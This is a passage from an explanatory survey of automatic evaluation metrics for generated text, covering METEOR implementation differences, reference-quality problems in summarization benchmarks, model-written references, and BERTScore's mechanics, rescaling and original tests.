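Papers classify METEOR differently. Zhang and colleagues group it with the n-gram metrics, and *MemPrivacy* (2026) uses it with BLEU and ROUGE-L to measure "lexical and sequence-level consistency". Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*, count it as a semantic metric, along with two embedding-based scores. METEOR gives credit for some different words that share a meaning, which ROUGE never does. But it can only match pairs that its stemmer, synonym list or paraphrase table provides, and it treats all other differing words as entirely different. This limitation matters more for reworded text than the extra credit does, so it makes sense to treat METEOR as a lexical overlap metric.

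Classing METEOR as a semantic score can change a paper's headline figures. Guo and colleagues average METEOR with two embedding-based scores to get a single semantic score. For GPT-4.1-mini, the embedding-based scores were 56.3 and 59.7 and METEOR was 19.5, so including METEOR lowered the average from 58.0 to 45.2. The lower figure is misleading as a measure of shared meaning because METEOR runs on a different scale.

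### Different software, different scores

Many researchers who report METEOR today use the older formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it as the definition of METEOR. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) uses NLTK's version, which defaults to the 2005 parameters (Krishna, *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*) and has no paraphrase table or separate weights for function words. Hugging Face's METEOR program calls NLTK's version, so it has the same defaults and omissions. It also averages sentence scores, whereas Banerjee and Lavie pooled the matches and chunks of the whole test set before computing a system's score.

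*Meh-Tricks*, a student project at the University of Göttingen listed on ecosyste.ms, measured how much the choice of software affects METEOR scores. It scored the first three sentences of about 13,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles as summaries. Four Python packages that run the official Java program gave about 0.22, while NLTK and Hugging Face both gave 0.38. The project lists the paraphrases, word weights and tuned parameters in version 1.5 as differences between the two groups. Version 1.5's harsher penalty probably explains much of the gap. The gap is 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas the eight models that Guo and colleagues tested without their agent system were less than 2 points apart on METEOR.

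NLTK also differs from the 2005 design by looking for synonyms after stemming the words, and a stem is often not a word. "Choose" and "prefer" share a synonym set, but the stemmer turns "choose" into "choos", which isn't in WordNet, so NLTK misses the match. The forum post *A request for someone to verify this fix please* describes an earlier bug that could make NLTK count near matches such as "create" and "creates" twice, so some scores came out above 1.

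Readers often can't tell which version produced a score. The Göttingen project's automated search of 1,613 papers that mention METEOR found that 34% cited a software package and none listed the parameters. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found a similar problem across automatic metrics. Authors named the library for only 34.2% of the metrics in papers at INLG, a conference on text generation, and 42.6% at ACL, a larger conference on language processing.

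## Why a good rewording can score low against a single reference

A candidate can score low because it words the reference's content differently, reports different content, is longer or shorter than the reference, or is compared with a poor reference. Only the first cause is a failure of word matching. In the other three cases, even a metric that compared meanings perfectly would give a low score if it used only that one reference.

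### Causes of a low score

Writers who report the same facts can share few words. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarize a news story about the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium, which found no buyer at an auction. Some of the writers had to say when the auction took place, who owned the letters, and when they went up on the stadium. One of these writers said the letters "were not sold", and another that the auction "failed to produce any bids". A reader would learn almost the same things from both summaries, but without stemming, one scores a ROUGE-1 F1 of only 0.47 against the other, and a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.17.

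Writers who had no questions to answer also chose different facts. One mentioned that the auction house was selling Mets memorabilia too, while another gave the minimum estimate of $300,000. Kryściński and colleagues measured this disagreement on 100 articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, by asking five writers per article to highlight the sentences they had relied on. An average of 5.4 sentences per article were highlighted by at least one writer, but only 0.6 by three or more. All five agreed on about one sentence in every 36 articles. With the three questions to guide them, three or more writers agreed on 1.4 sentences per article.

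Other studies found similar disagreement. In *HighRES* (2019), ten people highlighted the important parts of each of 50 articles, and together they marked 38% of the text. The paper attributes their low agreement mainly to differing opinions on what mattered. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025), a study of Norwegian news, reports that writers had to make more choices about what mattered with interviews, reviews and opinion pieces than with other articles.

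Differences in content can lower scores even when writers avoid rewording. In *GUMSum*, Liu and Zeldes (2023) limited summaries to one sentence of at most 380 characters and told writers not to replace the source's words with synonyms. Twelve students then wrote second summaries of 24 documents under the same guidelines. The second summaries scored 38.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, 12.7 on ROUGE-2 and 28.4 on ROUGE-L against the first. Since the rules left little room for synonyms, most of the mismatch probably came from what the writers included and how they arranged it.

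Length also affects the score because a short candidate loses recall and a long one loses precision. Whether a deduction for length is fair depends on what the summary is for. In the study by Liu and Zeldes, GPT-3's summaries averaged 138 characters and the human ones 272. Raters mostly judged the GPT-3 summaries to be only moderately good substitutes for reading the text, so it was fair to deduct some points for what they left out.

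Some references are bad summaries. The CNN and Daily Mail collection uses the bullet points that accompanied each article online as its reference summary. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate these references from 1 to 5 alongside the output of summarization systems. The references got 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while the summarization model BART got 4.18 and 4.25. Even copying the first three sentences of each article got 4.16 and 4.14. Many references read badly because they join separate bullet points together, and some contain links to other stories. One, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with an instruction to click for more Manchester United news. Kryściński and colleagues found easily detectable flaws, such as links and leftover web code, in about 4% of the collection's test references. A good summary would omit this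 material and lose recall as a result.

A reference can also leave out too much. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the key facts in 1,800 conversations, and people decided the doubtful cases. The existing human references covered 39% of these facts, while the weakest of 28 language models covered 43% and GPT-5 covered 82%. Suppose a reference contains four of ten equally long key facts, and a candidate contains those four in identical words plus four more. The candidate's precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, although it is the better summary.

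The comparison is a little unfair to the human writers because the model listed about 15 key facts per conversation, more than a short summary could hold, and some datasets required very short summaries. But brevity doesn't explain why the conversations supported only 82% of the statements in the human references, compared with 93% of those in the weakest model's summaries.

Finally, a reworded text may score low because it is wrong. Among the older systems that Fabbri and colleagues studied, those that departed more from the article's wording tended to make more factual errors. The share of novel bigrams had a Kendall correlation of −0.54 with the experts' ratings of factual consistency, so the low scores of these systems were partly justified.

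### How losses compound

Rewording lowers ROUGE-N scores much faster for larger n than for ROUGE-1. Suppose a writer replaces some of a reference's words one for one, keeping each word with probability p, independently of the others. A run of n words then stays intact with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.6, a bigram stays intact with probability 0.36 and a four-word run with probability about 0.13. If p is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.66.

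A heavy rewording therefore scores about 30 points lower than a light one on ROUGE-1, 45 lower on ROUGE-2 and 53 lower on ROUGE-4, even if readers think both texts are equally good. BLEU has the same problem because it combines match scores for runs of one to four words.

Real rewording doesn't change words independently, and their arrangement makes a large difference. Here are three ways to replace 40% of the words in a 20-word sentence:

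| Which words change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word with probability 0.4, independently (expected scores) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| The first eight | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Eight spread out, so that at most two neighboring words survive | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0 |

Rewording tends to keep or drop names, figures and set phrases whole, which brings a text closer to the second row. Kryściński and colleagues scored the first three sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles against the references and got 40.2 on ROUGE-1, 17.5 on ROUGE-2, 9.9 on ROUGE-3 and 6.5 on ROUGE-4. If each word matched independently, a ROUGE-1 of 40.2 would imply 16.2, 6.5 and 2.6 for the other three. These estimates are nearly right for bigrams but much too low for four-word runs, because once two words in a row match, the next one is more likely to match.

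The assumption can also predict too high a score. Squaring the ROUGE-1 score of the two auction summaries predicts a ROUGE-2 of 0.22, but the actual score is 0.17. It is lower because some of their shared words, such as "to" and "for", have different neighbors in each text. Changing the sentence structure has a similar effect. "The gunman was killed by police" contains all four words of "police killed the gunman" but only one of its three bigrams.

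### How much the choice of reference matters

If two good summaries can differ this much, a system's score depends partly on whose summary is the reference. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, also titled *References Matter*, on three datasets with several human summaries per document. The last column shows the average ROUGE-L of a human summary scored against the others for the same document.

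| Dataset | Documents | Human summaries per document | Average length in words and punctuation marks | Human ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 43 | 28.5 |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 52 | 27.5 |
| DUC2004 | 489 news articles | 4 for most | 12 | 24.9 |

SummEval, by Fabbri and colleagues, contains one original CNN or Daily Mail reference per article and ten more that Kryściński and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. The DUC2004 summaries come from a task that set a limit of 75 characters and accepted lists of keywords. Casola and colleagues scored the output of sixteen systems from 2017 to 2019 on SummEval. On all three datasets, they scored the output of four language models: Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 (the 7B version) and a small Llama 3.

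On SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries of a single article spanned about 35 points on average, with each summary scored against its best match among the others. The systems' scores spanned less than 20 points, and those of the four language models much less. Casola and colleagues point out that these figures are not strictly comparable, because they scored the human and machine summaries against different sets of references. Ranges also tend to widen with more texts, and there were eleven human summaries but only four from language models. Even so, the human summaries clearly differed a great deal.

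The original CNN and Daily Mail references did particularly badly. When Casola and colleagues scored them against the ten newer summaries, they scored lower than every system's output on the n-gram metrics in all but one case.

#### Do the rankings hold?

Large swings on single documents might average out over a dataset. To test this, Casola and colleagues drew one reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. They then computed Kendall's tau between each pair of rankings, so a value of 1 means the choice of reference made no difference to the ranking. The table gives the average for each metric, including BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings to predict a quality score.

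| Metric, with one reference | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For ROUGE-1 on SummEval, a tau of 0.51 means that changing the references reversed the order of about a quarter of the system pairs. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed five to ten of them to be as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging over the references worked better, and ROUGE-L became more stable than BERTScore with more than three.

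BERTScore did well on SummEval but worst on GUMSum, probably because it gave the four language models there nearly equal scores. With all five references, the scores ranged from 90.2 to 90.4, so a tiny change could reorder the models. The values on DUC2004 may be high because the models' scores were further apart, with ROUGE-1 ranging from 37 to 48, and because averaging over 489 documents removes more noise than averaging over GUMSum's 48. Casola and colleagues suggest instead that the stability comes from the very short summaries.

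A stable ranking can still be wrong. METEOR and BLEURT were the most stable metrics on GUMSum, but with all five references both ranked GPT-4o first, and human readers disagreed with that ranking.

#### Human ratings of the same summaries

Casola and colleagues asked three master's students in computational linguistics to rate the GUMSum summaries from 1 to 5, without saying who or what had written them. For each document, the students rated five human summaries and four from language models.

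| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| Humans | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

Claude's summaries matched or beat the human ones on every criterion. The other models did better than the human summaries on some criteria and worse on others, and GPT-4o had the lowest coherence of all. The students also picked the best of nine summaries for each document. They chose Claude's 17% of the time and the average human summary 9%, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

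If a model's summaries are as good as the references, similarity to the references is no longer a useful measure of quality. A model could write better summaries than the human ones and score lower because its summaries differ from them.

On single summaries, every metric correlated weakly or not at all with the human ratings, and the correlations were generally lower on GUMSum than for the older systems on SummEval. On SummEval, BERTScore correlated best with the ratings on every criterion except consistency, where METEOR and averaged ROUGE did better. Extra references raised the correlations on SummEval but made no difference or lowered them slightly on GUMSum. This may be partly because nearly all the average ratings on GUMSum lie between 4 and 5, which leaves little variation for a metric to track.

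The GUMSum results come from 48 documents, four models and three raters. Four models form only six pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau by a third. Casola and colleagues didn't attempt a system-level correlation with so few systems. Some of the gaps in the ratings, such as the 0.02 between GPT-4o and Llama 3 on relevance, are too small to be meaningful. The models may also have seen some of the documents in training. The study didn't test whether heavily reworded summaries lose more points than lightly reworded ones of equal quality, so it is evidence that references are unreliable, but not direct evidence that scores understate the quality of reworded summaries.

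### Adding more references

A second or third reference gives a candidate more wordings and more content to match, but the evidence that this improves agreement with human ratings is mixed. Kryściński and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's correlation with ratings of relevance was 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five and 0.05 with ten. Casola and colleagues used the same ten extra references and found that they improved agreement. The results may differ because Kryściński and colleagues used ratings from crowd workers, while Casola and colleagues used ratings from the SummEval experts. When Fabbri and colleagues had both groups rate the same summaries, the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated.

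In translation, the kind of reference may matter more than the number. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared BLEU with human judgments of 22 translation systems. Using several references instead of one did not improve the correlation. Replacing a standard reference with a paraphrase of it did improve the correlation, even though it made the BLEU scores much lower.

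No practical number of references can cover every good wording. *Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) estimates that even a short ungrammatical sentence has more than 1,000 valid corrections on average. The references include so few of these that a system often loses points for a valid change, which gives developers a reason to build systems that change little. The paper found that existing systems often made about a tenth as many corrections as a person. Summaries can vary even more, because the writer also chooses what to include.

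#### References written by language models

Language models can supply extra references cheaply. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each human reference in ten ways, for example with synonyms, in a different order or in less formal language. In one of their examples, the reference is "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved" and the candidate is "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana." Adding three rewritten references raised the candidate's BLEU from 0.014 to 0.251 and its BERTScore from 0.923 to 0.958.

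The rewritten references also improved agreement with human judges, which is stronger evidence than higher scores alone, since extra references raise the scores of bad candidates too. For single sentences translated from Chinese to English, Kendall's tau rose from 0.145 to 0.194 for BLEU and from 0.316 to 0.342 for BERTScore. BLEU gained the most, as one would expect if its low agreement came partly from differences in wording, but with eleven references it still agreed with the judges much less than BERTScore did with one. On SummEval, the rewritten references improved nearly all the correlations for ROUGE, BERTScore and MoverScore.

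Taking the highest score among the references gave the best results. With the average, most metrics did worse, and several did worse than with a single reference. This seems to conflict with the finding that averaging makes ROUGE rankings more stable, but the two studies used different kinds of references. Rewritten versions of one reference all have the same content, so matching the closest version is enough. Separate human summaries differ in content, and an average depends less on which facts any one writer chose.

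The method therefore addresses only the first cause of low scores. If the original reference omits an important fact or contains a link to another story, most of its rewritten versions will too. Tang and colleagues also warn that rewriting technical terms in fields such as medicine and finance could make the references inaccurate.

Extra references written by language models may also cover a narrower range of good answers than the same number written by people. Casola and colleagues found that summaries of the same document by different models resembled one another much more than summaries by different people did, especially in meaning and sentence structure.

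References written by a language model might also favor that model's candidates. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write source texts for translation tests in languages with little training data. Each model's texts were more similar to each other than to the other models' texts, even on unrelated topics. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test and judged the translations. The study tested source texts, not references, and the bias was harder to detect in widely used languages, so it only suggests that references could introduce a similar bias. Tang and colleagues couldn't have detected such a bias on SummEval, because its summaries come from systems that predate GPT-3.5.

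Model-written references are already used where human ones don't exist. For the 2026 WMT translation evaluation, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic quality scores to select one translation of each. Their first selection method chose text in the wrong language for about 150 documents, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, so they added a penalty for the wrong language. Human judges later rated the final references about as high as the strongest competing systems when the selected translation came from a leading model, but up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale when it did not. A system could therefore lose points for translating better than its reference.

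## BERTScore: comparing words by their contextual embeddings

BERTScore compares the words of two texts by the similarity of their contextual embeddings, so it can match reworded text to a single reference without a synonym list. Word-matching metrics can use extra references to cover more wordings.

### From two texts to one score

BERTScore takes five steps:

1. It splits both texts into *tokens*. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word becomes several pieces.
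2. It runs each text through a language model such as BERT, which assigns every token a contextual embedding.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token.
4. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other text.
5. It averages the similarities of these matches. The average over the candidate's tokens is precision, and the average over the reference's tokens is recall.

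If the candidate's tokens have the vectors u₁ to uₘ and the reference's tokens have the vectors v₁ to vₙ, then

precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

recall = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as it does for ROUGE. If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, these formulas would give ROUGE-1 without clipping. When there are several references, BERTScore keeps the highest score, as METEOR does.

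Here is a small example with invented similarities. The candidate consists of the tokens c and d, and the reference of a and b.

| | a | b | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.6 | a (0.9) |
| d | 0.8 | 0.2 | a (0.8) |
| Best match | c (0.9) | c (0.6) | |

Precision is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and recall is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, so F1 is about 0.80.

Both c and d match a, because BERTScore lets any number of tokens share a partner. If each token could have only one, the best pairing would be c with b and d with a, and the average similarity would be 0.70. MoverScore, by contrast, matches all the words of the two texts at once. Under BERTScore, a candidate that repeats one point of the reference in different words can therefore keep a high precision. Its recall should be lower, but a reference token with no real counterpart still gets the similarity of the closest candidate token,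 as b does here with 0.6.

The matching step also ignores word order. If a candidate swaps the police and the gunman, each word can still match the same word in the reference. The swap can affect the score only through the embeddings, which change somewhat when a word plays a different role in the sentence.

### Giving rare words more weight

In the formulas above, "the" counts as much as "gunman". BERTScore has an option to weight each token by its *inverse document frequency* (idf), which is higher for tokens that occur in fewer of the test set's references:

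idf(w) = −log(share of references that contain w)

Recall then becomes a weighted average of the best similarities, and precision changes in the same way. Suppose that the test set has 1,000 references, of which 500 contain a and 10 contain b. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.69 and 4.61:

recall = (0.69 × 0.9 + 4.61 × 0.6) / (0.69 + 4.61) = 0.64

Recall falls from 0.75 to 0.64 because the candidate has no good match for the rarer token. The weights are the same for every system on a test set but differ between test sets. They are also unreliable when there are few references. Among ten references, an ordinary word that happens to occur in only one gets the same weight as a rare technical term. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped in some tests but not others, and their software leaves it off by default.

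### Choosing a model and a layer

BERT and its successors process text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each model by comparing each layer's BERTScores with human ratings of translations from 2016. Middle layers tended to work best, and agreement with the ratings dropped in the last ones. They chose layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT model, layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large (a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT), and layer 7 of 24 for XLNet-large.

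The BERTScore package from Zhang and colleagues uses layer 17 of RoBERTa-large by default for English, and it has a setting for scientific English that uses SciBERT. The package's page now recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI instead, because its scores agree better with human ratings. "MNLI" refers to extra training on pairs of sentences, in which the model learns to tell whether one sentence follows from the other.

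Much larger models don't necessarily make BERTScore agree better with human judgments. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed BERTScore from every layer of relatives of BERT and of generative models such as Qwen3. They compared the results with people's choices between automatic transcripts of French speech. The best relatives of BERT did about as well as the best generative models, which are far larger. The best layer varied so much between models that the researchers could not predict it. Transcripts usually differ from their references by a few misrecognized words, so these results may not carry over to reworded text.

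The default model can process only 510 tokens, and the software cuts off the rest, so the last paragraphs of a long summary may have no effect on the score.

BERTScores computed with different settings are not comparable, so readers need to know which settings a paper used. The software prints a code that records the model, layer, weighting and version, and Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives equivalent details: DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, layer 40, rescaled scores and no idf weighting.

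### Why raw scores are so high

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore uses only a small part of that range. With RoBERTa-large, scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post by three of the metric's developers.

The main reason is that contextual embeddings tend to point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) describes them as occupying a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early generative model, two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity close to 1 on average.

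Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few of the numbers in each vector. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the default model, random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.13 for the older word2vec. Three of the 768 numbers in each RoBERTa-base vector accounted for nearly 95% of that model's average.

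For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, because both start with the same large number. Without that number, they would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity would be 0.

BERTScore's matching raises the scores further because it takes each token's highest similarity to any token in the other sentence, and in a sentence of twenty words, one is likely to be fairly close. Two unrelated English sentences also tend to share words such as "the" and a final full stop.

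### Rescaling, and what a high score means

Zhang and colleagues offer rescaled scores that are easier to read. They paired random sentences from the web, scored each pair as if one sentence were the candidate and the other its reference, and used the average as a baseline b. The rescaled score is

rescaled = (raw − b) / (1 − b)

A pair that scores no better than the average random pair gets 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. Each combination of language, model and layer has its own baselines for precision, recall and F1.

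For the default English model, the baseline is about 0.83. The Zhang and colleagues package page includes an example in which a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies a baseline of 0.831. A raw score of 0.88 therefore becomes

(0.88 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.29

Researchers sometimes use BERTScore to check whether a summary with a low ROUGE score kept the meaning in other words. Suppose a summary has a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 and a raw BERTScore of 0.88. These scores don't prove that it kept the meaning, because unrelated sentences also have low word overlap and average a raw BERTScore of about 0.83, only 0.05 lower. Rescaling the summary's BERTScore so that 0.83 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 gives 0.29. This doesn't prove that the summary lost the meaning either, since 0.29 is a position on a scale and not the share of the content that survived.

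Fixed cut-offs for raw scores have the same problem. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after shortening the prompt. It treats a raw BERTScore above 0.95 as essentially equivalent and one below 0.85 as a meaningful divergence. With the default English model, these cut-offs become 0.71 and 0.12 after rescaling, so an answer could score barely higher than an unrelated sentence and still not count as a meaningful divergence.

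Raw scores from different embedding models can't be compared. An English-to-German translation system tested by Zhang and colleagues had a raw F1 of 0.867 with multilingual BERT, which rescaled to 0.656. With the default English model, the same raw score would rescale to about 0.22.

Rescaling only shifts and stretches the scores, so it doesn't change the ranking of candidates or the correlation with human ratings, and it can't correct errors in the similarities. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant numbers did more than add a constant to every similarity. After they removed the top three from RoBERTa-base's last layer, similarities computed from the remaining 765 numbers explained only 30% of the variation in the original ones. The default BERTScore uses a middle layer of a larger model, where the effect may be weaker.

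#### A baseline from the same kind of text

Even after rescaling, a score of 0 may be too low a baseline. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight language models answer 11,528 questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum. They scored each answer against all the direct human replies and kept the best match. For comparison, they also scored answers from other questions.

| | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
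|---|---|---|
| Answers to the right question, range of five models | 85.3 to 86.6 | 19.8 to 26.6 |
| Answers to a different question, average | 84.2 | 13.8 |

Before rescaling, real answers scored only one to two points higher than mismatched ones. Rescaling widened the gap to 6–13 points, but the mismatched answers still scored 13.8 instead of 0. They probably scored higher than random web sentences because they shared the replies' informal style and each had many replies to match. Scoring deliberately mismatched texts from the same dataset is an easy way to find the lowest score to expect.

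Even with a better model and rescaled scores, BERTScore may not track content. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trained a model to reconstruct a text from another language model's internal activity. One version used BERTScore to choose the better and worse reconstructions for the model to learn from. The average BERTScore barely changed, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the source's gist and detail, as measured by answers to questions about the source. When a language model chose the examples by gist or by detail, both measures improved substantially while BERTScore fell.

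#### The effect of length

BERTScore F1 tends to favor candidates that are no longer than the reference, whereas METEOR favors long ones. BERTScore matches each candidate token to a reference token, and an extra token about something the reference doesn't mention usually gets only a poor match, which lowers precision.

In the study by Krishnappa and colleagues, the two models with the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words, had the highest precision, and the two with the longest, averaging about 32 and 33 words, had the lowest. Adjusting for answer length reduced the largest gap in precision between two models from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09, and the largest gap in F1 from 0.53 to 0.11.

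*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that BERTScore tended to fall as answers got longer relative to their references (a correlation of −0.37). Mistral Large 3 ranked first in factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked second in factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore. Length had almost no effect on the factual correctness score, which compares lists of claims taken from the answer and the reference. A lower BERTScore for a wordy model is therefore not evidence that it got the content wrong, though users who asked for short answers may want longer ones to score lower.

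### The original tests

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on translations and image captions. The tests predate today's large language models, and none of them used summaries of whole documents, although one small test used shortened sentences and paragraphs.

#### Translation

The main translation test used data from WMT18, a 2018 evaluation with 149 systems and 14 language pairs. BLEU represented the n-gram metrics. The table shows the results for translation into English, with Pearson correlations for whole systems and Kendall's tau for single sentences.

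| Translated from | Systems | BLEU, systems | BERTScore F1, systems | BLEU, sentences | BERTScore F1, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
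| Chinese | 14 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BERTScore agreed with the judges more than BLEU did on single sentences from every language. Its tau of 0.550 for German means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 78% of pairs as the judges did, compared with 71% for BLEU. For Chinese, the figures are 63% and 59%.

For whole systems, BLEU left little room for improvement except on Turkish, where BERTScore did worse. Its recall had a correlation of only 0.054 with human judgments, while its precision had a correlation of 0.791. With only five systems to compare, one misplaced system can cause such a result. Zhang and colleagues also created 10,000 artificial systems by choosing one of the real systems' translations at random for each sentence. On these, BERTScore F1 reached a correlation of 0.760 for Turkish, compared with 0.586 for BLEU.

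BERTScore's advantage was also small at finding the best system. Given 100 of the artificial German-to-English systems, BERTScore picked people's top-rated one 82% of the time and BLEU picked it 80% of the time. For Czech, where the task was much harder, the figures were 18% and 13%.

Individual sentences show what the embeddings can and can't match. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from 2016 by human score, BERTScore and BLEU, with rank 1 for the translation closest to its reference:

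| Reference | Candidate | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs | Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000 | 119 | 39 | 441 |
| There are, indeed, multiple variables at play. | In fact, several variables play a role. | 30 | 446 | 552 |
| All that stuff sure does take a toll. | All of this certainly exacts its toll. | 90 | 454 | 547 |
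| Currently the majority of staff are men. | At the moment the men predominate among the staff. | 77 | 525 | 553 |

In the first row, BERTScore matches "reduce" with "cut" and handles the new word order. The other three candidates are good paraphrases, but both metrics rank them near the bottom. BERTScore can therefore also score reworded text too low, particularly when the whole sentence changes rather than a word or two. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Others in the same set contain factual errors that BERTScore missed.

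#### Image captions

The caption test used twelve systems from a 2015 competition, with about five human captions for each image. Zhang and colleagues correlated each metric's scores with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption.

| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.61 |
| SPICE, designed for captions | 0.76 |
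| BERTScore precision | −0.11 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.89 |
| BERTScore recall with idf weighting | 0.92 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |

BERTScore recall correlated much better with human judgments of image captions than ROUGE-L and METEOR did, but the correlation for BERTScore F1 was only about half of METEOR's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judges cared most about whether a caption mentioned the main objects in the picture, which recall rewards. F1 also includes precision, which falls when a caption adds details missing from the reference, even correct ones.

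This makes the result less useful for choosing a metric. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use, but a researcher who followed that advice here would have chosen a worse metric than METEOR. The 0.89 comes from the best of three versions, and nobody can tell in advance which version will suit a new task. With only twelve systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the figures for F1 and ROUGE-L are both consistent with no correlation.

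#### Sentences with swapped words

The third test used PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A good metric should score true paraphrases higher than such swaps, so Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that each metric scored a random paraphrase pair above a random non-paraphrase pair. Guessing gives 0.5. They also tested the metrics on ordinary pairs of questions from Quora.

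| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

ROUGE-L and METEOR fall almost to chance on the swapped pairs, while BERTScore keeps much of its accuracy. The embeddings evidently carry some information about word order, but BERTScore still gets nearly a third of the comparisons wrong. A BERT model trained specifically on such pairs reached 0.831.

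PAWS tests whether a metric gives too much credit for shared words. The ordinary question pairs come closer to testing whether it scores reworded text too low, because duplicate questions often use different words. On those pairs, BERTScore led METEOR by only 0.006.

#### Shortened text

An appendix to the BERTScore paper reports a test on sentences and short paragraphs that had been condensed, partly in new words. Human judges rated how well each shortened text kept the original meaning. BERTScore recall correlated with these ratings at 0.64 and F1 at 0.58, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.51 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore precision correlated better than recall with ratings of grammar, at 0.47 against 0.29. Of the paper's tests, this is the closest to summarization, but condensing a sentence involves far fewer choices about what to include than summarizing an article.

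## MoverScore: matching all words of two texts at once

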